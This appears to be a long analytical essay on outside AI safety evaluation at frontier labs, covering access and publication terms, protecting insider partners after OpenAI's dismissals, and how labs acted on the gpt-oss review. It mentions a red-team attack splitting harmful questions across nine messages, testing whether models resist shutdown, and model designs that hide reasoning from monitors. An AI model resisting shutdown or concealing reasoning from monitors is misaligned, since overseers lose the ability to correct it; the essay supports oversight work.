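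Apollo will find it hard to check that promise. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo argues that an independent assessment requires an employee's level of access, including all the useful data, logs and documentation, even if the developer would prefer to hide them. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, gives the example of testing whether a model resists being switched off. A model may do well because its developer trained it for that test, and an evaluator can establish this only with access to the training data and logs.

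During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had pointed out gaps. They could see the gaps because they already had part of the set. Someone who requests records one claim at a time may never learn what else exists, so any agreement would benefit from an index of the relevant records that gives a reason for each one the lab withholds.

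### Access to staff

Anthropic's employees may share information outside the excluded categories with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive, as Boise State Public Radio reports. Apollo can publish information from its talks with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

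The attestation requirement has some merit as a rule of evidence. An engineer may be wrong about another team's work, and readers would give her remark more weight if it appeared in a published assessment. Asking for an attestation also makes someone at OpenAI check whether she was right.

An employee who believes that her team skipped a safety test before a launch may well decide to keep quiet. If she is not on the approved list, she cannot discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. Even if she is on the list, Apollo may have to ask OpenAI to confirm something that only three people could have told it. METR's proposal of 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff would protect her better.

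OpenAI replied to its critics that there are no standards in the field for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors may ask to talk to employees who aren't on the list, and can use a set process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. This makes the list more flexible than it first sounds, though an employee with something awkward to say would still need OpenAI's permission to say it.

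Escorts can also discourage people from speaking freely. In the July exercise, OpenAI's staff accompanied both outside researchers on site, and the labs have since discussed having employees observe embedded teams at work. Such supervision is a reasonable defence against leaks, but an agreement could exempt interviews, which don't require access to source code.

An approved list of contacts could even help with lasting change, because employees chosen by management presumably have permission to spend time on the work. But they may not be the people who would run a new practice, so the outsiders should be able to add names as the work moves from finding problems to fixing them. Each contact should also have a deputy in case the contact leaves. Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, is one of three safety employees OpenAI has since dismissed.

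### Duration

Short visits cost less, expose fewer of the lab's secrets, and end before the outsiders grow used to the place. They give outsiders enough time to find a fault, but often not enough to see what the lab does about it. METR and Redwood had three weeks at OpenAI in the summer. Apollo's four months might be enough to see OpenAI respond to an early finding, but Apollo will see whether the response survives a major model release only if there is one in that time. The press reports give no end date for METR's stay at Anthropic.

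A contract could get more out of the same number of days by splitting them between visits. Apollo might, for example, spend three and a half months at OpenAI now and two weeks after the next major release. SecureBio already does something similar at Anthropic. It published a pilot review of one risk report and has returned for the next, so it can see whether its earlier comments made any difference.

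### Publication and redaction

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, which the company says it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted information. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. OpenAI has also agreed to let Apollo describe the terms and limits of the work, which the 2025 contract treated as confidential.

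METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring system, but agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

A redaction right is easier to accept when somebody outside the lab can see what is missing. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which assessed the danger that the model might undermine the company's work. It judged the redactions against four criteria, the first of which was their scope. Readers still have to trust the evaluator, and the missing part may be the part they most want. In November, for example, Anthropic redacted the discussion of bottlenecks from a METR report on how fast AI was speeding up the company's research, which Mowshowitz complains about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

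Evaluators may also soften a report when no clause requires it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by the findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they admitted that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A contract that already guaranteed the next visit would ease that worry a little.

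A lab can also almost veto a report by delaying it. If the lab spends six months considering its redactions, readers will by then be asking about a newer model. METR's October proposals call for timely publication. An agreement could, for example, give the lab 30 days to request redactions, after which the evaluators may publish.

The lab's engineers can be given the full private report, so they do not need a published one in order to act. A right to publish gives the outsiders some leverage if the engineers' managers ignore the private report. A report published at the end of the visit comes too early to provide that leverage, because the lab has hardly had time to do anything. The outsiders also need permission to publish a shorter report some months later on what the lab did about each finding. Apollo has promised two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations, but neither is a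 follow-up of this kind.

### Payment and other business

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government money should pay for such work in the long term. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that their partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture may evaluate other developers and Anthropic may bring in other evaluators. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to offer all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, never on condition of a particular result, and some assessors declined the offer.

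On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter from evaluators on what independence should mean. More than 200 have now signed. The signatories said that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, and that evaluators should refuse any payment that depends on their findings and have no "other significant commercial business" with the labs.

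Accenture appears to fail that last condition. Tom's Guide points out that it has a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership they announced in December 2025. The worry is that a harsh report could cost Accenture far more than its evaluation fee, though the letter does not object to payment as such. Anthropic itself lists economic and operational independence from the company under evaluation among the things an evaluator needs, along with expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Accenture could fairly say that it is too large to depend on one AI lab, but Faculty's evaluators will still know that their colleagues make money from the lab's success.

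An evaluator that refuses payment can still face doubts about its independence. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An unpaid evaluator may also have to drop its follow-up work when its donors want it to do something else.

A retest helps make changes last, but somebody has to pay for it. If the lab pays for each visit separately, it can avoid a retest by never ordering one. It would be better for the lab to pay for the retest at the start, or for the evaluator to set aside its own money before the engagement begins.

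### What the lab must do with a finding

Suppose the terms had let the red team that beat a chatbot's filter with nine harmless-looking messages see every system it asked for, speak to anyone it liked and publish a frank report. The lab could still do nothing about the findings. Three more terms would make this harder: a named owner for each finding, a deadline for the lab's reply, and a right for the red team to return and retest.

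The finding's owner should be an employee who can change the filter or go straight to someone who can. If the contract names only "the safety team", each member may assume a colleague is dealing with the finding. The owner might reasonably fear taking the blame for a fault she did not cause, so the contract should say that her job is to answer the finding.

Setting a deadline for the lab to respond to findings works better than setting one for fixing them. An engineer can change a filter in a week, but a change to training may have to wait for the next model, so a fixed deadline for repairs would encourage hasty patches. Any lab can say within 30 days whether it accepts a finding, rejects it for stated reasons, or needs more evidence. OpenAI responded in much the same way after the gpt-oss review.

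A right to retest lets the red team resend the nine messages once the lab says it has repaired the filter. The team should send them again after the next major release, along with some new attacks, to see whether the lab is still testing for split-up questions. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability they found that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified this. METR's next assessment of the monitors would be a good time to check.

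Repeating an attack and reporting the result doesn't require an evaluator to direct a lab's engineers, which labs don't want, or to pursue repairs, which could lead it to manage them and compromise its later judgment. Those concerns are reasonable, but these terms were more likely left out because evaluators had to fight for more basic things. METR's October proposals ask for private interviews, timely publication and openness about limits and redactions, and the open letter calls for broad access, control of findings and protection from retaliation. Apollo's principles are also mostly about access and disclosure.

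The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. Neither contract is public in full, so a term marked "undisclosed" may still be in the contract.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Access to systems | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, with three excluded categories | Material relevant to the claims, for agreed models and periods |
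| Access to staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | Contacts whom OpenAI approves; attestation or independent proof before publication |
| Duration | Undisclosed | Four months |
| Payment | METR uses its own funds | Undisclosed |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may criticise | Two reports; redactions whose effect Apollo may explain |
| Named owner for each finding | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
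| Deadline for the lab's reply | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Right to return and retest | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### A checklist, and some warning signs

Before they sign, outsiders who want a change to last should be able to answer these questions:

- Does the scope include a practice as well as a model, and may we report problems outside it?
- Will the lab give us an index of its records and a reason for each one it withholds?
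- Can employees talk to us in private, and who takes over if our main contact leaves?
- How long does the lab have to request redactions, and may we publish if it misses the date?
- Who at the lab will answer each finding, and by when?
- When do we come back, with what access, and who has already paid for it?
- May we publish what the lab did about our findings?

Some agreements let outsiders report many findings but do little to make the lab act on them. One sign is a contract with pages on confidentiality and a single line in which the lab promises to "consider" the results. Another is a list of contacts from the legal and policy departments that includes nobody who builds or runs the system. Outsiders should also be wary if their access ends on the day they deliver the report, or if the lab alone decides when a finding counts as resolved. If they can win only one concession, they should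 probably ask for a return visit on a fixed date, since it would take a few days of the lab's time and give its engineers a reason to have the repairs ready.

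## Finding and protecting the insiders who will carry the change

A repair will still be in place when outsiders return to retest it only if someone at the lab has the skill, time and authority to maintain it. One employee rarely has all three, so a change needs several insider partners of different ranks. These partners take a risk by helping, because colleagues may come to see them as the auditors' friends. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom believe they lost their jobs over how they talked to outside evaluators.

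### Four people a change needs

Suppose the red team behind the nine-message attack wants the lab to test every new model for attacks of that kind. The engineer who runs the filter can say whether that is practical, because she knows that the release process leaves two hours for automated tests and who will complain if they take three. If nobody consults her, a colleague may write tests that take nine hours, and staff will skip them the first time a launch is late.

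The safety researcher understands that the attack worked because the filter judges messages one at a time, and he can think of other ways to exploit that weakness. Without him, the engineer might just block those nine messages and write a test to confirm that they stay blocked. The filter would pass that test for years while missing similar attacks.

Both of them work for a manager who decides how they spend their week and how much computing power they get. If she hasn't agreed to the work, they will do it in the evenings and stop when something urgent comes up.

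The change also needs someone who can delay a release. If a model fails the tests and is released anyway, staff will correctly conclude that the tests don't matter. An executive can delay a release, as can some board committees. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has this power, and OpenAI says the committee reviewed the launch criteria and safety results for the o1 model in 2024. But a committee like this depends on what management tells it. Its members won't know if many of the tests are out of date unless the engineer or the researcher can reach them.

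Outsiders tend to meet a lab's safety researchers first, because the two groups read the same papers and already agree. These researchers often have the least say over the release schedule. Outsiders can usefully ask them who could make the new practice fail by doing nothing, and should meet that person next.

### The same rule in two hospitals

Daily work can stay the same even when senior people support a change and the rule is clear, as Katherine Kellogg of MIT found when she studied surgeons. Surgical residents, the doctors training to be surgeons, often used to work 100 hours a week or more in the United States. In 2003 the body that accredits their training limited them to 80. Hospitals set up night teams so that interns, the most junior residents, could hand over their patients in the evening and go home.

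Kellogg spent 15 months observing two teaching hospitals, which she calls Advent and Bayshore, and reported the results in *Operating Room* (2009). Both hospitals faced the same outside rule, had top managers who supported it, and introduced night teams. Interns at Advent came to use the teams, while those at Bayshore kept staying late to finish the work themselves.

The resistance came from the middle of the hierarchy, among the senior residents who supervised the interns. Many of them had worked the long hours themselves and thought that a proper surgeon stayed with his patients. An intern who handed over her routine tasks at six o'clock risked looking weak to them, and the hospital director's approval did little to help her at that moment. Some senior residents at both hospitals wanted the change, but neither they nor the interns could bring it about alone.

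Kellogg attributed the difference to "relational spaces", settings where reformers could talk face to face, away from defenders of the old practice, and which included people from every rank the new practice depended on. Advent's reformers had such spaces, but Bayshore's did not. In these spaces, interns learned which seniors would back them, and the reformers worked out together how to answer objections. An intern who has heard a senior resident say he wants her to go home can hand over her patients the next evening with some confidence.

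Kellogg had too few cases for a statistical comparison, and two hospitals can differ in many ways, so her explanation rests on close observation of how events unfolded. The hospitals also faced an accreditor that could punish them, whereas a lab can usually ignore an outsider's finding without penalty. I am therefore cautious about expecting the same meetings to achieve as much at a lab.

The warning about middle managers applies best to AI labs. A chief executive may promise a new test and an engineer may want to run it, but the practice can still end if the engineer's team lead shows annoyance every time it delays a build.

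A lab's version of a relational space could be as simple as a weekly half-hour meeting for the engineer, the safety researcher and one sympathetic manager, without the people whose launches the tests delay. Outsiders can help start it. An evaluator who interviews three employees separately may be the only person who knows that all three want the same thing, and she can introduce them with their permission.

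### Loyal critics and what it costs them

Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully's *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995) describes the kind of employee who tends to come to such a meeting. These "tempered radicals" are committed to their organisation and also to a cause at odds with its culture. Meyerson and Scully drew partly on their own position as feminists in business schools.

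People in this position can look like hypocrites to both sides, and they are often lonely. They may also keep quiet until they have been promoted, and find by then that they have stopped caring. Meyerson and Scully recommended small wins and friendships with people outside the organization who share the cause. At a lab, a small win might be running the nine-message attack against one model before asking for a policy that covers all of them. Outside evaluators can be these friends, although the friendships may make an employer suspicious. The article is an essay about what the position is like, so it helps little in estimating how often tempered radicals succeed.

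Interviews with technology workers give a similar picture. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations about efforts to make AI products fairer and more accountable. Many did this work on top of their official jobs, and their employers' performance measures seldom rewarded it. Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed staff whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get ethics prioritised when it competed with product launches, and to express their work in the metrics their companies rewarded. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from colleagues they relied on. Raising problems was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

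Both studies report only the reformers' side, and mostly concern issues such as bias at ordinary technology companies. But reorganisation is a problem at frontier labs too. OpenAI split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Since May 2024, it had also closed its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, according to The Next Web's report on the departure of OpenAI's head of safety systems. An evaluator whose only partner at OpenAI was on the preparedness team would have needed a new one after the split.

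### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety at OpenAI and publicly criticised the industry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that Korbak posted on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers.

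Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what led up to this. Over the summer, people at several labs were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning, which would make them harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies to rule out such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The channel mixed ranks, as Kellogg's relational spaces did, but a junior engineer might hesitate to share a half-formed doubt in front of the chief scientist. Balesni and others then wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and, with OpenAI's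 authorisation, sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He argued internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and also on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

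On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

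OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note in which OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. The leaders also denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

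The researchers deny leaking anything. CNBC (2026) reported that Korbak and Balesni said publicly that they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him this reason only verbally and without details, although "talking to METR was my job". He suspects the real reason was his campaign to keep models' reasoning visible. Greenblatt also denies passing confidential information to The Information.

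Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling* repeats her account from TechCrunch's report of 8 October. She says she had received the access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she then accidentally opened a confidential message on her phone and told the executive soon afterwards. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access, so its actual objection is unclear.

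Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this on the public evidence. The researchers may have sent something they shouldn't have, perhaps without realising it, and OpenAI may have good legal reasons for not saying what it was. Mowshowitz allows for this in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, although he thinks OpenAI's record justifies suspicion. But the company declined to tell TechCrunch which policies the three had broken, so an employee who wants to help the next evaluator can't tell what to avoid.

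Balesni wrote in a post on X, reported by CNBC, that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, and Mowshowitz notes that people still at OpenAI had not commented. The account is still plausible, since staff would have reason to be careful even if every accusation were true.

In their letter, the three urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a pretext for dropping outside auditors. OpenAI kept them, as its November agreements show. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The approved contact lists in the November agreements partly meet that request, though mainly by limiting who may talk.

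### Arrangements that would protect a partner

Korbak had an official role, and Balesni says he had permission to discuss the proposal. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time" and coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. None of this protected them, so an insider partner needs something more definite than a role and an informal conversation.

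Written permission could fit on half a page. It would name the employee and the outsiders she may talk to, list the subjects and types of document she may share, and give an end date. It should also specify which channels she may use, whether messages may disappear, and who can decide unclear cases within a day or two. Korbak says disappearing messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but OpenAI's investigators treated them as grounds for suspicion, a disagreement that one sentence of written permission in August could have settled. A senior person with authority over both research and security should sign the note, because a research director's approval may not bind the security team.

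Such a note also helps the lab, since a real leak is easier to recognise when everybody knows which contact is permitted. The note might make conversations stiffer, but outsiders share responsibility for their partners' safety. An evaluator who receives an unexpected message on Signal should ask whether the lab allows it before she replies. She should also ask her partners before thanking them by name in a published report.

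Each change should have at least two partners, in different teams and under different managers. OpenAI removed three people in one afternoon, all from the same circle of safety researchers, so a second safety researcher would have been a poor backup for the first. An engineer who maintains the system would be a better choice because she is less likely to campaign publicly and has practical reasons to want the tests to work.

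Partners and managers will sometimes disagree over what an outsider may see, as Korbak and Glaese did. The two sides should agree beforehand on an arbiter who is outside the partner's chain of command and has no part in security investigations. A member of the board's safety committee could do it. If the lab wants to remove or discipline a partner over contact with the outsiders, it should give the partner its reasons in writing and show the arbiter the evidence. The lab could still dismiss people and keep the details private, but the evaluators would know that somebody other than the accuser had reviewed the case.

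Most partners will leave for ordinary reasons. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after both of its leaders left, and its AGI Readiness team ended when Miles Brundage resigned. A successor named in advance should already have the passwords, attend the meetings and sometimes run the tests. The partner's manager needs a successor too, because a new manager who never agreed to the work can cancel it without feeling she has broken a promise. Cancelling it is harder if the work is in somebody's job description and counts in their performance review, which would also address the complaint that Rakova and colleagues heard.

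Executives' support can fade as well. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described in 2024 how Meta, Google and Twitter had hired idealistic people to build safeguards, and how those teams later lost backing and money. Outsiders should therefore try to get commitments of staff and computing power while the finding still alarms everyone.

### Internal audit as a standing partner

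A permanent team could keep track of a change as partners come and go. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposed such a team for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. Internal auditors are employees who continually assess how well a company manages its risks. They report directly to the board and are independent of senior management. They check whether everyone, including the safety team that builds and runs protections, is doing what they claim.

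Schuett argues that an internal audit team would make risk management more effective and give the board a more accurate picture and whistleblowers someone to contact. It could also solve some practical problems for outsiders. When Apollo leaves OpenAI after four months, for example, the team could take over its list of findings, ask whoever is responsible for each one to prove it has been fixed, and tell the board which fixes are overdue. An engineer who doubts that a test really ran could take her evidence to internal auditors who are already cleared to see it, so the lab would have no reason to search her phone for leaks.

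However, internal auditors could not run the tests themselves, because their profession's standards presume that an auditor cannot be objective about work she was responsible for in the past year. This self-review threat also complicates hiring, since the people best able to audit a lab's training methods are probably those who have been working on them. They might have to spend their first year auditing something else.

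Schuett concedes that internal audit costs money, slows things down and depends on the auditors' willingness to find fault. He also says there is little empirical evidence for its benefits. One well-known success came at the telecoms company WorldCom in 2002, when Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team uncovered billions of dollars in false accounting. The chief financial officer, who was also her boss, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the head of the board's audit committee instead, and the board dismissed the chief financial officer. Cooper needed a way past her own manager, though one case can't show how often internal auditors prevail.

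OpenAI's record of dissolving safety teams suggests that an internal audit team could also disappear in a reorganisation. The board, rather than the chief executive, should therefore appoint the team's head, set its budget and approve any decision to close it. Internal auditors would still be employees, so readers outside the company will want an independent assessment. Outsiders who return for a retest could start by asking the internal team for its list of open findings.

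## Writing findings that lab engineers act on

A finding can stay open for months because nobody knows what would close it. If a red team recommends that a lab "improve robustness in long conversations", the engineer who gets the recommendation won't know where to start, and an internal auditor won't be able to tell whether she has finished. Outsiders choose the wording, so it helps them to know which recommendations labs have acted on.

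Labs and reviewers rarely publish enough for readers to tell whether a lab acted on a reviewer's findings. The fullest record comes from the 2025 review of gpt-oss, in which outside assessors checked how OpenAI had tested the worst that a malicious user could do with the model. OpenAI and METR each published an account of what happened to the assessors' recommendations, and the accounts differ in places.

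### Twenty-two recommendations

OpenAI wanted to know whether someone could train gpt-oss until it reached "High" capability, a level in OpenAI's frontier safety framework. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already tried the experiment on another of its models, o4-mini. OpenAI gave the reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang) a draft paper and details of the training data, and the researchers who wrote the paper answered questions for an hour.

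The reviewers sent back 22 recommendations. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company acted on 11 of them, 9 from the 12 that reviewers had marked as high urgency and 2 from the other 10.

METR alone submitted 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. METR reports that OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The table lists 5 of the 6 urgent items as implemented and 1 as partly addressed.

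The urgency counts don't quite add up either. If METR submitted 17 of the 22 requests, the other reviewers submitted 5, and even if all 5 were urgent, the urgent total would be 11, not 12. OpenAI may have merged duplicates or split some requests. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact ratios. OpenAI was also scoring its own response, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

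Three of METR's urgent items concerned ProtocolQA, a test that describes a failed laboratory experiment and asks how to correct the procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all of the company's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. OpenAI might have to classify a model that passed ProtocolQA too as High, so METR wanted to be sure that a low score meant the model really lacked the ability.

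In response, OpenAI used o3 to put errors into existing laboratory protocols and then trained gpt-oss to find them (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Even after this training, gpt-oss could not debug protocols as well as the experts. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that the model did not reach High, and OpenAI released it. The reviewers improved the evidence behind that decision, though neither account suggests that they changed the decision.

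The other urgent items mostly asked OpenAI to show or explain something. METR wanted to know how much money, skill and data OpenAI assumed an attacker would have, and how often the model had failed a question because it refused to answer. It also asked for plots showing whether scores rose when the model had more computing power to work on each question. METR was fairly generous in its scoring. It had asked for these plots in both biology and cybersecurity, noted that OpenAI had provided them for one evaluation, and still counted the item as implemented. (OpenAI says it added plots for both.)

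In the partly addressed item, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, with a justification for the criteria and for including ProtocolQA. OpenAI explained what ProtocolQA measured that its other tests did not, but it published no clear criteria. Its model card still lists the item as implemented, which may be why OpenAI counted nine and METR eight. Because METR had put an easy request and a hard one into the same recommendation, OpenAI could answer the easy one and mark the whole recommendation as implemented. If METR had made two recommendations, it would have been clear that OpenAI had implemented only one of them.

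### What the 14-day rule left out

OpenAI's guidelines limited reviewers to recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned better elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do) or additional tests, and were feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines also covered mitigations. METR suggested one mitigation, at low priority, and its table does not list it as implemented.

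An engineer can add a dataset, repeat a test or redraw a plot in just under three weeks, but she can't show in that time that OpenAI will do the same for its next open model, which may not exist yet. The rule therefore favoured fixes over practices before anyone had considered their merits. It also affects how to read the adoption rate, because OpenAI left half the list undone even though its own guidelines had already excluded anything slow.

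There is still a good case for the rule. OpenAI could not recall the model once people had downloaded it, so advice about the experiment was most useful before the release. A time limit also keeps reviewers from giving engineers a wish list. But the reviewers could have written a second list for after the release, with later deadlines and different owners. This matters beyond gpt-oss because OpenAI hopes to use methodology reviews wherever outsiders cannot practically run a test themselves. Some later reviews will have more time. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research group Transluce, describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

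Of METR's six urgent items, the request for High criteria was the closest to a standing practice. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the High and Critical levels each bring specific operational commitments, so whoever sets the criteria for High also decides which future models will need stronger safeguards. OpenAI publishes some relevant thresholds. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, for example, the indicative threshold is 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. But METR could not find how many such thresholds a model would have to pass before OpenAI called it High.

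Wallace and colleagues call the decision "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and more. METR raised the matter again after they published. OpenAI then said that it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR had also compared the published paper with an earlier draft on this point, and OpenAI asked it to remove the comparison because drafts were confidential.

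The 14-day limit probably didn't hold this item up. If the thresholds already existed, an employee could have copied them out in an afternoon. It seems more likely that OpenAI didn't want to disclose them or be bound by them. A lab has some reason to avoid a mechanical rule, since these tests only approximate real danger. For example, o3 had beaten the experts on most of OpenAI's biology tests, but OpenAI judged that it hadn't reached High. As a compromise, METR suggested that the lab could update its thresholds if it showed the new ones to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them. The lab could still overrule a threshold, but reviewers would know it had done so.

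Another reviewer, or perhaps METR itself, also asked OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from the same criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused because the test gave a signal that no other test did, and added that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. Someone who wants to change such criteria should probably write to the people who maintain the framework and ask for a decision at its next revision, since a team preparing a launch can always truthfully say that it isn't responsible for the framework.

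### Why the urgent items did better

Subtracting the urgent items from METR's totals gives the breakdown below.

| Type of recommendation | Urgent items implemented | Other items implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 |

Perhaps the "urgent" label worked because OpenAI's researchers had little time and spent it on what the reviewers cared about most. If so, reviewers should rank their recommendations and give few of them the top rank. Twelve urgent items out of 22 is already a lot, and reviewers who notice that labs act on urgent items will be tempted to mark more items urgent.

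The urgent items may also have been easier. OpenAI could state its assumptions about attackers in a few sentences, while five of METR's eleven other items asked for additional tests, which may need new questions and experts to answer them for comparison. The type of request can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI implemented all four urgent elicitation items but only one of the three less urgent ones. But elicitation items can also differ in difficulty, and nobody has published how many hours each one took.

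OpenAI might have done some of this work anyway. Wallace and colleagues say they built the protocol-debugging data because the model had fallen furthest short of experts on that task in their first experiments. METR recommended much the same thing, but an outsider can't tell whether its recommendation caused the work, made it happen sooner or matched what OpenAI already planned.

Refusing an urgent item also took OpenAI more effort. The company told METR why it declined each of METR's items that it rejected, but its model card gives public reasons only for the three urgent refusals. A request is easier to drop when the explanation won't be made public, so reviewers can ask for a published reason for every refusal, whatever its urgency.

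One review of 22 items is too little evidence to tell these explanations apart. The next reviewers could begin to do so by asking an engineer, when each recommendation arrives, how much work it would take and whether the lab had already planned it.

### Faster repairs, by way of comparison

Government testers got quicker results from OpenAI that summer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), US CAISI reported two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. From May to August, UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. It met with OpenAI about once a week and tested the system again after each round of fixes. By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially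 stronger.

These details come from OpenAI, which had an interest in describing the work as a success. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirm the collaborations but give no figures of their own. OpenAI says it triaged UK AISI's reports and some led to various repairs, but it doesn't say how many reports it closed.

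Security findings have several advantages over advice about methods. A hole in a live product endangers users today, and large software companies usually have staff whose job is to receive and fix reported holes. Showing that an attack works also leaves less to argue about. CAISI at first believed that its two vulnerabilities were useless to attackers, but further analysis showed otherwise. If it had reported them before that analysis, they might have joined a long queue of minor bugs. The weekly meetings must have helped UK AISI too, because an engineer who didn't understand a report could ask about it within days. The gpt-oss reviewers, by contrast, had their one-hour session before they wrote their recommendations.

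However, a fast response is poor evidence that a practice changed. CAISI's two findings led to two fixes, but OpenAI's account mentions no new routine to catch similar problems. UK AISI's reports led to larger repairs: changes to the product's configuration, to policy enforcement and to the training of classifiers, the models that flag dangerous content. The most likely start of a new practice is the collection of UK AISI's attacks that OpenAI used to measure its monitoring. OpenAI could run that collection on every later version of the monitor, but it doesn't say whether it does.

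UK AISI tested repeatedly, since OpenAI did not tie the testing to a single launch. But because a government institute did the testing, the practice would stop if the institute lost its funding or access.

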